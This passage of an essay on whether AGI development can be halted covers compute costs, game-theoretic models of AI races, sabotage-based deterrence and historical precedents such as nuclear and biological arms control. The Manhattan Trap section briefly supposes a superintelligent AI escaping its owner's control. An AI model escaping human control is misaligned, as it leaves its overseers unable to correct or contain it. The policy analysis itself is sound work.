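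In chess, most researchers had tried to give computers a human grasp of the game. The machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied instead on searching enormous numbers of moves. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, though the programs also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, entrants that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did far more calculation. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and simple shapes. Sutton called the lesson bitter because researchers had spent years on work that turned out not to matter.

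If Sutton is right, governments have little hope of controlling AI by suppressing ideas, because the ideas that matter are few and general. But his lesson also supports the case that AI can be controlled, because if progress comes mainly from compute, withholding compute should slow it. He wrote that massively more computation "inevitably becomes available", which fairly described decades when nobody restricted it. He was also comparing methods, and did not say how much compute would be enough for AGI.

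Sutton has since questioned whether the bitter lesson applies to language models. When Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in *Richard Sutton* (2025), he said language models exploit computation but also depend on a vast amount of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, and he described the lesson as an observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70. AI's impressive mathematical proofs since then don't settle his objection, because he had already set mathematics apart as a kind of planning that doesn't require learning about the physical world. If he is right, the published method lacks something needed for AGI, and whoever finds it could keep it secret for a while.

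Yet Sutton also told Patel that AI, or people enhanced by it, will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now. His argument has four steps: no government or consensus directs the whole world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they will go on to superintelligence, and the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. In the first step, he describes today's politics. In the second and third, he predicts that research will continue, which is the point in dispute. Still, his argument doesn't depend on the current method being the right one, so a setback for language models would not refute it.

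### How soon cheaper compute brings in new builders

If training an AGI would cost C dollars today and that cost halves every h years, a builder with B dollars can afford it after h × log₂(C/B) years. The table uses an invented starting cost of $100 billion.

| Builder's budget | Wait if the cost halves every year | Wait if it halves every three years |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 3 years | 10 years |
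| $100 million | 10 years | 30 years |
| $1 million | 17 years | 50 years |

The claim that someone will eventually be able to build AGI is therefore very different from the claim that anyone will soon be able to. Slowing the fall in costs would delay builders more than raising the cost would. If the cost halves every year, a tax that doubled it would delay each builder by only one year, but a policy that slowed the halving to once every three years would triple each builder's wait.

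How fast costs fall also depends on what people do. Chipmakers pay for new factories out of sales, and researchers need compute to test more efficient methods. A ban on large training runs would reduce sales and experiments, so costs would probably fall more slowly than they have while companies were competing. But unless costs stopped falling, a lasting ban would have to restrain smaller and smaller groups.

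### Easy nukes

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful atomic energy as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines a world in which a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough to make one.

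Szilard would have wanted to keep his discovery secret, but he could only have persuaded his colleagues to stop publishing by telling them why. If he had convinced President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics, the government would have had to close every university physics department, and the dismissed physicists would have guessed at the reason until some of them worked it out. Even if none of them talked, scientists abroad would have made the same discovery.

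It would have been hard for the government to control the materials instead, because civilisation cannot do without metal and pieces of glass would have lain about the countryside for years. In the scenario Bostrom calls optimistic, extortionists and people who are merely curious blow up cities, until the survivors live without glass or electricity and the police execute offenders on the spot. In his pessimistic scenario, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build another bomb.

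He uses the story to introduce the vulnerable world hypothesis. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states cannot reliably prevent serious crimes, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of economic output for over a decade. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true.

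Bostrom concludes that a general defence would need far more effective preventive policing and global governance strong enough to bind states on matters of vital security. His example of such policing is a "freedom tag" that everyone would wear around the neck, with cameras and microphones that AI would monitor all day. He calculates that at $140 per person each year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of economic output. He says little about the dangers of such a system, on the grounds that people already know them. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

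Frontier AI currently resembles the real atomic bomb more than the imaginary one. Knowledge of the real bomb spread quickly. The Soviet Union tested one four years after the United States, and Bostrom thinks it would have needed only a year or two longer without its spies. Yet just nine states have nuclear weapons, largely because the material is hard to make. Bostrom recommends discouraging research on enriching uranium with lasers, which could let people make bomb material in smaller plants with less energy. Algorithmic progress lowers the barrier to AGI in a similar way.

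The motives also differ. A few people would use easy nukes despite the threat of punishment, because they want destruction and don't care whether they get caught. Most people who want AGI want money, prestige or security, and the prospect of prison or of losing their company might well deter them.

States are harder to deter. Bostrom imagines that the leaders of the Manhattan Project had calculated a 1 per cent chance that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to rule it out. He thinks they might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. He names AI among the technologies that could one day put states in a similar position. He argues that domestic surveillance would not solve that problem because the states themselves would be taking the risk.

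### Whether an ordinary computer is enough

Chips would be as hard to control as glass if ordinary computers could produce AGI. The forum post *Is it possible to prevent AGI?* argues that they probably can. It points out that almost any computer from the past decade with four gigabytes of memory can run a small language model that converses at least as well as a ten-year-old. It also cites the researcher Steve Byrnes, who estimates that AGI would need a modern gaming computer, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and estimates that a home computer from 1995 would do. The post suggests that only machines from about 1985 would be safely too weak, and concludes that stopping AGI is close to impossible.

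But running a model takes far less compute than training one, as the writer acknowledged in a later correction. Weaker home computers could not train a comparable model, and even a powerful one would probably need about a decade, a smaller network and carefully chosen text. The post recommends models that Google and OpenAI trained in data centres. A model that can hold a conversation is also still far from able to do nearly all intellectual work.

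Byrnes's estimate is also about running AGI. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) gave a 75 per cent chance that one of the best gaming computers of January 2023 could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. He raised this to 85 per cent for a machine on sale ten years later. He assumed for both figures that he already knew how to build such an AI and that people had spent a few years making it efficient. He introduced the figures with the words "I don't know".

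These estimates matter more once someone has trained the first AGI. If a gaming computer can run it, anyone who obtains the weights can use it, and controls on data centres will have come too late. The hypothetical training run described earlier would take a single data-centre chip 475 years. For one chip to finish it in a year, chips and methods together would have to improve 475-fold, or about nine doublings. Regulators who can watch large data centres therefore have some time, but they have to act before anyone trains the first AGI.

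### Who would carry on

Amodei favours denying authoritarian states chips and the machines that make them, which doesn't require those states to agree. He says that export controls are simple and "appear to mostly just work". In one footnote he says that the possible delay is a few years at most, because these states will eventually make their own chips. In another he says that China will take many years to do so.

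If the democracies stopped together and kept withholding chips from authoritarian states, those states would continue, as he predicts, but with much less compute at first. His reasoning shows that the democracies would eventually lose their lead under such a halt. That is a serious objection to a permanent halt, but it doesn't show that a substantial slowdown is untenable.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), agrees with Amodei about export controls and thinks the 2023 letter calling for a pause was a mistake. But he thinks the current path is likely to kill everyone, and is dismayed that the head of the supposedly responsible company can offer only a "slight moderation". He objects in particular that Amodei never discusses building the capacity to slow down or intervene later. Mowshowitz suspects this is because Amodei cannot risk saying such things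 in public.

The omission is hard to defend, because Amodei himself sees a decent chance that "much more significant action" will one day be warranted. A government taking such action would need to know where the large data centres are and have people able to inspect them, and it could not arrange this quickly. It can prepare without believing that a halt would be wise or even feasible today.

Mowshowitz also quotes Harlan Stewart, another critic, who noticed that the burden of proof had moved. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that, until it had sufficient evidence otherwise, it should assume AI might be extremely hard to make safe. In 2026 Amodei wanted stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" before supporting drastic measures. Waiting for such evidence makes prevention harder, because more developers can afford to build AGI each year. But neither critic shows that rivals would stop if Anthropic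 did, so Amodei's prediction about other companies still has to be tested.

### What would have to be measured

Researchers could test how much of the method is public by giving a competent outside team the published papers and the same chips as a leading company, then comparing the resulting models. If the team needed twice as much compute to reach the same ability, the company's secrets would be worth a factor of two in compute. A similar trial could measure how much depends on experience. A team whose members had never managed a large training run would attempt one, first alone and then with help from the best available AI model.

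To test the claim about compute, researchers would need to hold methods fixed and measure how ability changes as compute grows. The tests should include work that is hard to check, such as managing a company for a year, because proofs and programs are unusually easy to score and developers can train on them directly. If ability at the hard-to-check work levelled off as compute grew, AGI would need something the published method lacks.

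The useful measure of falling costs is the price of reaching a fixed level of ability, with separate estimates for the effects of cheaper chips and better methods. Researchers would also need to know how much of the fall would continue if nobody could do large training runs. They can't learn this directly from existing measurements, which come from a period of almost free competition. Comparing companies or countries with different access to chips would give at least a rough idea.

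The number of people who want AGI enough to build it despite a ban is the hardest thing to measure, because companies have reasons to exaggerate their determination and governments have reasons to hide theirs. Their behavior under existing restrictions is better evidence, such as whether they smuggle chips, pay for their own factories or settle for weaker models. Even a good count would have to be considered alongside the cost of building AGI. However many willing builders there are, they pose no immediate threat to a ban unless at least one of them can get the compute, though one is enough to break it.

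## Models of rivalry: when would competitors agree to stop?

People who say "if we stop, others will not" are predicting what their rivals will do and making a claim about payoffs, which are what each side gains or loses from each combination of choices. A company that races today might prefer that everyone stop, or it might race even if it knew that everyone else had stopped. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, can distinguish these situations.

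Suppose two countries each decide whether to race to build AGI or hold back. The table gives invented payoffs for one of them. The other country's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

A competitor does better by holding back if the rival is certain to hold back (4 against 3), and by racing if the rival is certain to race (2 against 0). When the rival's choice is uncertain, let q be the probability that it holds back. Holding back is then worth 4q on average, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Holding back is at least as good as racing when 4q ≥ 2 + q, which means q must be at least 2/3.

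If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 2 + 3q. Holding back is at least as good only if 4q ≥ 2 + 3q, which would require q to be at least 2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the country races even if it trusts its rival completely. Both countries reason this way and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each if both held back.

Game theorists call the original version a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. The version with the 5 is a prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation. Rivals in a stag hunt will stop if they trust each other enough, but trust doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, where someone has to change the payoffs, for instance by punishing whoever races.

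Extra rivals make cooperation in a stag hunt harder. If five rivals decide independently and a single racer spoils the outcome, each must be about 92 per cent likely to comply to give a two-thirds chance that all five do.

### Which beliefs lead to which game

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) show how countries' beliefs about AI determine which game they are playing. Two countries each choose careful or accelerated development. The one that builds AGI first receives A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 per cent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the danger of accidents, misuse or war.

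A country that accelerates against a careful rival therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, they are in a coordination game like the stag hunt. For example, if A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, the gain is 12. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 and acceleration adds one percentage point to the risk, the expected loss c is 10 and both countries race. If acceleration adds two points, c is 20 and mutual restraint becomes stable.

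With these payoffs, the trust that restraint requires is the gain divided by the loss, which is 12/20, or 60 per cent, when acceleration adds two points of risk, and 12 per cent when it adds ten. Someone who expects AGI to bring dominance and feels sure of controlling it is describing a prisoner's dilemma, while someone who thinks a rushed AGI could kill everybody, including its builders, is describing a stag hunt in which restraint requires little trust.

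The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that defenders of racing assume the wrong game. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is an example. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, and concludes that countries will cut safety to the minimum. But the formula has no term for catastrophe, so a country that pauses always loses. The model may describe governments that ignore the risk, but it can't show how governments would act if they took it seriously.

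Governments can also change course over time, so Abraham and colleagues add a version in which AGI might arrive in any round and both countries earn returns from ordinary AI until it does. If one country cheats, the other can punish it by accelerating from then on. This threat works best when careful development earns good returns and AGI is probably still far away. When being first is worth more than the risk, cooperation gets harder to sustain as AGI approaches, because less time remains to punish cheating. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that risks that build up over time could also create conditions for cooperation.

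The RAND report assumes that a single country accelerating creates the full risk of catastrophe. This assumption favours racing, because a second country adds no danger by joining and so has no reason to hold back. If each additional racer made catastrophe more likely, a sufficiently worried country would hold back even if others did not.

### Racing to the precipice

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

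A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Enmity of this kind has already brought a competitor into the real race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts how Elon Musk presented xAI as a corrective to rivals whose AI he considered misaligned.

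Cutting safety a little makes a team more likely to win but makes its victory more dangerous. If the n teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, they settle on a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1 (full safety), where μ is the range of skill and e is the level of enmity. More teams or more enmity lower the safety level, while a wider range of skill raises it because cutting corners then has less influence on who wins.

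The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these probabilities of disaster when enmity is 1 and μ is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge is dangerous here because teams can use it to judge when cutting corners is worthwhile. If everyone's skill is public, the leader sacrifices safety whenever the runner-up is close behind. If teams know only their own skill, the weak ones take the risks. In that case, extra teams can reduce the danger, because the winner of a large field is unlikely to be weak. With μ at 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent.

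No team in this model can decline to build AI. Every race ends with a winner, and a winner that takes full precautions is certain to get a safe AI. The model can therefore show how rivalry shapes AI, but not whether rivals would agree to prevent it. Disaster is also never worse than losing to a hated rival, so teams have more reason to skimp on precautions than they would if they feared extinction.

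### Models in which rivals can slow down

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removes that limit on how bad a disaster can be. In its model, two states choose between racing to superintelligence, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and pausing to make it safe. If the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to win, the paper's formulas imply that a mutual pause becomes stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Under the same conditions, a state would pause regardless of its rival only if that ratio were nearly nine. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk, the threshold for a stable mutual pause would rise from 1.6 to 2.9.

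When one state is far ahead, the two have different incentives. A leader that would win 95 per cent of the time if both raced or both paused can accept the risk of pausing whatever its rival does. The laggard still races unless a catastrophe would be about four times as bad as a safe victory is good, because the leader's pause gives it a rare chance to overtake.

Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing and that a moratorium may be closer to states' self-interest than people assume. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The pause they model is also milder than a ban, because one of two pausing states still eventually wins with a safe superintelligence. The result therefore supports delaying superintelligence more than preventing it.

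*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, a fraction of the top speed of AI development. If the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may strike at any time and end both companies' profits. A company's profit grows at rate α as its own AI improves and shrinks at rate β as its rival's improves.

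The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise as an effective rate of disaster. If that rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies can't sustain permanent pacing. If it is between that value and (1 − g)α, either racing or pacing can persist, depending on what each company expects of the other. If it is above (1 − g)α, it no longer makes sense for a company to race forever, even if its rival does. When α is 2 and β is 1, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1 if safety research moves at half speed (g = 0.5), and 0.1 and 0.2 if it moves at nine tenths of top speed (g = 0.9). Faster safety research makes pacing easier because companies that wait for it give up less growth.

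Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose companies reveal their models six months after building them, and doing safety research halves their speed. A company could then race for six months before its rival noticed, and gain a lead worth three months of work at full speed. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators track progress inside the companies. Armstrong and colleagues found that more information usually increases the danger, but the teams in their model choose once and cannot react. When companies can respond to each other, information also helps them catch cheating.

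The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about profit, so counting the harm to everyone else would strengthen the case for pacing. But even when the companies pace, their AI keeps improving as fast as safety research allows, so AGI still arrives unless that research stalls.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates three reasons for going too fast: impatience, disregard for the danger to others, and the wish to beat a rival. These call for different remedies. For example, making companies pay for the harm they cause would address their disregard for others, but a company might still want to beat its rivals.

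### The Manhattan trap

Supporters of an American race to superintelligence usually assume that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts both assumptions and argues that they also count against racing.

A rival that expects an AGI project to end its independence permanently has a reason to attack the data centres before the project succeeds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner if it escaped control, and a race leaves less time to prevent an escape. Even if the owner kept control, the few people in charge would have the same military advantage over their own country, which would make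 a coup easier. Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed, rational states are in a trust dilemma, their name for the stag hunt.

Their own example shows how much this conclusion depends on which risks leaders count. In it, the United States believes it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. If it holds back, it expects China to build one with 20 per cent probability, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, so it builds. Inspections could change that decision if they reduced the chance of China building one to less than 10 per cent. If the United States also believed that building carried a separate 15 per cent chance of a ruinous war, the total risk of building would be 23.5 per cent, and holding back would be safer.

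Leaders may accept only the parts of the argument they like. A president who believes AGI would bring a military advantage, trusts the engineers to keep control of it and expects rivals not to dare attack would still race to build it. Katzke and Futerman can fairly call these beliefs inconsistent, but governments often hold inconsistent beliefs.

The argument also applies better to superintelligence than to AGI. Katzke and Futerman note that a country might benefit from AGI gradually, by using it throughout its economy, whether or not it was first. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because its military and civilian uses are almost impossible to tell apart. They say a project to build superintelligence would be easier to distinguish. It will be harder to distinguish if companies reach superintelligence by improving the models they already sell.

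### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A government that doesn't trust its rival can try to change the rival's payoffs by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the payoff for racing alone was 5. If sabotage wrecked half of such attempts, leaving the racer with 1 each time, the average payoff would fall to 3 and the game would be a stag hunt again.

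The attacks would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres and perhaps on other targets. The main trigger would be fully automated AI research, in which large numbers of AIs design their successors without human researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that such projects are vulnerable because the largest data centres are hard to bury, most companies have lax security and the supply chain for chips is fragile.

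The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) supports an international halt but doubts that this threat would secure one. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that AI takes over research gradually, so a state could approach the trigger in steps that each seem too small to justify an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* adds that a rival's progress would be harder to observe than the proposal allows for.

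MIRI also expects sabotage to delay projects rather than stop them. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian equipment for enriching uranium, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Developers who discover sabotage during training can go back to an earlier copy of the model. In war games about superintelligence, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of compute.

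In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether sabotage would deter anyone. As Hendrycks and Khoja summarise the objection, a state loses its programme whether it stops or is attacked, so it has little to lose by continuing. In the numerical example, a racer whose project fails would then still get 4. A state that races alone would get 4.5 on average, making the game a prisoner's dilemma again.

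Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined racer would have to spend heavily on protecting itself, and that threats could still steer it away from the riskiest methods. They add that deterrence can work without a precise trigger. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But the start of automated research may be less obvious than an attack on a power grid.

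Hendrycks and Khoja also say that much of the danger comes from the race itself and would exist even without their proposal. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects the race to stay peaceful, but a weaker one to someone comparing deterrence with an inspected agreement. They hope deterrence will lead to such an agreement, and they aim only to delay superintelligence for some years in the meantime. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also expect deterrence to slow progress without stopping it permanently. They warn that if projects became resistant to cyberattack, states could deter each other only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

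### Handing the lead to authoritarian states

Opponents of a halt often argue that it would let China win. When the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, said that stopping unilaterally would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel and colleagues report that the think tank pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

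This is the 0 in the payoff table, the result of holding back while a rival races. It is a good reason not to stop alone, but not a reason to reject an agreement that both sides keep. The disagreement is therefore about whether China would sign such an agreement and whether the United States could verify China's compliance. The two governments have begun to talk about AI, but the talks don't show what either would do under pressure.

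A leader can also slow down without immediately falling behind. If the United States were a year ahead and halved its speed, a rival working at full speed would need two years to catch up. American developers would make one year's progress in that time, which would give them an extra year for safety work. A smaller lead would give them less time, so a two-month lead would provide only two extra months.

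In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the laggard races while the leader pauses, which gives this worry some support. A laggard that is far behind joins a pause only once a catastrophe is four times as bad as a safe victory is good. If the loser kept 30 per cent of the benefits instead of nothing, that threshold would fall to about 2.5 times. A promise to share the benefits could therefore make restraint more attractive to China, if China believed it.

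Several RAND researchers question how much being first would matter. Jackson (2026) argues that countries or companies that lose the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if they coped better with the disruption it caused. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to concentrate on withstanding the dangers, whoever wins. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In the terms of the earlier RAND model, resilience narrows the gap between A and B, and halving that gap halves the trust that restraint requires. Resilience would help much less if the winner could disarm everyone else within weeks.

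### What the payoffs leave open

All these results depend heavily on the payoffs that modellers assume, as a two-player game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows. Two careful developers get 59 each, while a reckless developer facing a careful one gets 121.6 unless there is a disaster. Mutual caution is stable only if recklessness leads to disaster at least 51.5 per cent of the time. The threshold is so high because a disaster only wipes out the reckless developer's winnings. If it left that developer with −1,000 instead of zero, a risk of 5.6 per cent would be enough.

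Nobody has measured how likely losing control of AGI is or how much harm it would do, and rivals may estimate these differently. In the RAND example, where accelerating alone gains 12, suppose one government puts the expected harm at 20 and the other puts it at 5. The less worried government races whatever its rival does. The more worried one knows this and races too, despite its higher estimate. An agreement would therefore require persuading or compensating the less worried government.

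Abraham and colleagues also assume that one of the two countries will certainly build AGI, so their results cannot be evidence that AGI is inevitable. They acknowledge that a future model could drop this assumption.

Countries are not single players either. Roussel and colleagues point out that American presidents face an election every four years, so a policy that would benefit the country over decades may lose to one that helps the governing party now. Inside companies, too, the people deciding whether to race may own shares that would lose value if the company stopped.

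## What history shows about technologies that were held back

The payoffs in these models are invented, but governments and scientists have faced similar choices about real technologies. They have tried to hold some back by treaty or law, some by agreement within a profession, and at least one by making it very expensive. A few of these efforts aimed to prevent a technology from being developed. More often, the technology already existed and they aimed to limit who had it, which is easier.

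### Nuclear weapons

In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence secretary, wrote that so far "no country has resisted the temptation" to make atomic weapons once it could. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009), a history of such forecasts, shows that many experts expected the pattern to continue. Also in 1960, the National Planning Association, an American research group, listed twelve countries that could each produce a few plutonium bombs within five years. In February 1963 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told President Kennedy to expect at least eight new nuclear powers within a decade. A month later Kennedy said publicly that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975 (Gard, 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*).

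In 2026 there are nine, which together had about 12,187 weapons at the start of the year, according to SIPRI's *World nuclear forces*.

McNamara's eight were China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of them eventually built bombs, and South Africa later dismantled its six. Yusuf finds that forecasters named every country that went on to get the bomb, but also many that never did, partly because they looked at what countries could build and neglected what those countries wanted. But they underestimated the Soviet Union. Five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949, American intelligence still considered mid-1953 the most likely date.

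Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, counts 28 states that gave up their nuclear ambitions and ten that built weapons. Egypt is the most surprising of the 28 because it abandoned its programme in the early 1970s, after losing a war to Israel and while Israel's own programme was becoming better known. If each new bomb forced neighbouring states to build their own, we would expect Egypt to have continued.

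Several things limited the number of countries with nuclear weapons. American promises of protection gave Germany and Japan a substitute for a bomb of their own. Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, recalled in a talk reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine that Sweden and Switzerland stopped early because of the cost, and that Argentina and Brazil gave up their programmes once the Cold War ended. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, allows five states to keep their weapons, while the other members promise not to build any and accept inspections of their nuclear material. Only four more countries have acquired the bomb since then, by History News Network's count.

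India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold equipment for enriching uranium to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Governments have also enforced restraint with conventional bombs. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States and Israel have attacked Iranian sites that were open to international inspectors.

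Those attacks may weaken the treaty. In November 2026 Iranian members of parliament were debating whether to leave it, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). The members' review conference in the spring ended without agreement, the third in a row to do so, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. Diplomats told the magazine Arms Control Today that the United States had insisted on language faulting Iran and that Iran refused to accept it.

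All this restraint began after the bomb existed. Nobody stopped the Manhattan Project or the Soviet bomb project. If a single AGI anywhere counts as failure, then by the same standard nuclear prevention had failed by 1945. For people who would settle for a small number of AGI builders under some kind of inspection, the nuclear case is the most encouraging one.

### Biological weapons

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons. It took effect in 1975, and nearly every country has joined. It does not provide for routine inspections, and an attempt to add them collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

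The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its programme, much of it hidden within a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on weapons made from anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. Iraq and South Africa ran smaller programmes in the 1980s.

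The hawkish American think tank NIPP (2026) expects that Americans would obey any AI treaty because their courts enforce treaties, while China would quietly ignore it. Its examples are German rearmament after the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct under nuclear arms control, but Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons program, would be a better example. That deception lasted nearly two decades and was exposed only through an accident and a defector.

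Soviet cheating did the United States surprisingly little harm, however. President Nixon had ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, because nuclear weapons already deterred attack. natezsharpe's blog post *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* makes a similar point: nobody could get rich from biological weapons and other weapons worked better, so they were relatively easy to give up. A country that kept a promise not to build AGI while a rival secretly built it might suffer far more.

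### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and splice it into another. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting DNA from viruses that cause tumours. They could not compel anyone, but scientists seem to have complied.

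The pause lasted about seven months, until some 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced it with graded precautions. The riskier the experiment, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and for some work researchers had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. The scientists agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into rules for the researchers it funded, and a scientist who broke them could lose a grant. One laboratory in San Francisco, racing to copy the insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA before the NIH had certified it, and then destroyed the results.

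Regulators relaxed the rules within a few years, as experience suggested that most of the work was safer than scientists had feared. By 1982 doctors could prescribe insulin made by engineered bacteria. Asilomar is a good precedent for shaping a technology, but not for preventing one. The scientists were also few, mostly relied on public money, and had not yet founded the companies that would make some of them rich. AI researchers could have held a similar conference more easily in 2012 than now.

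### Human cloning and edited babies

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. She was the only live birth from 277 attempts. Dozens of countries then banned human cloning, although the United States has no federal law against it and a 2005 United Nations declaration against it is not binding. Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018, which removed much of the doubt about whether the method could work in primates. Nearly thirty years after Dolly, nobody has shown that they have cloned a person.

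Restraint on editing the genes of embryos failed much sooner. In November 2018, about six years after biologists developed the cheap editing tool CRISPR, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. Other scientists condemned him almost unanimously, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, and no wave of imitators followed.

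One ambitious scientist with a small team and some willing parents was enough to break the taboo against creating gene-edited babies, and he was punished only after the children were born. A single breach of that taboo does limited harm, but a single AGI might cause all the harm that prevention was meant to avoid, so it matters a great deal whether a small team could build one.

### Machinery and encryption

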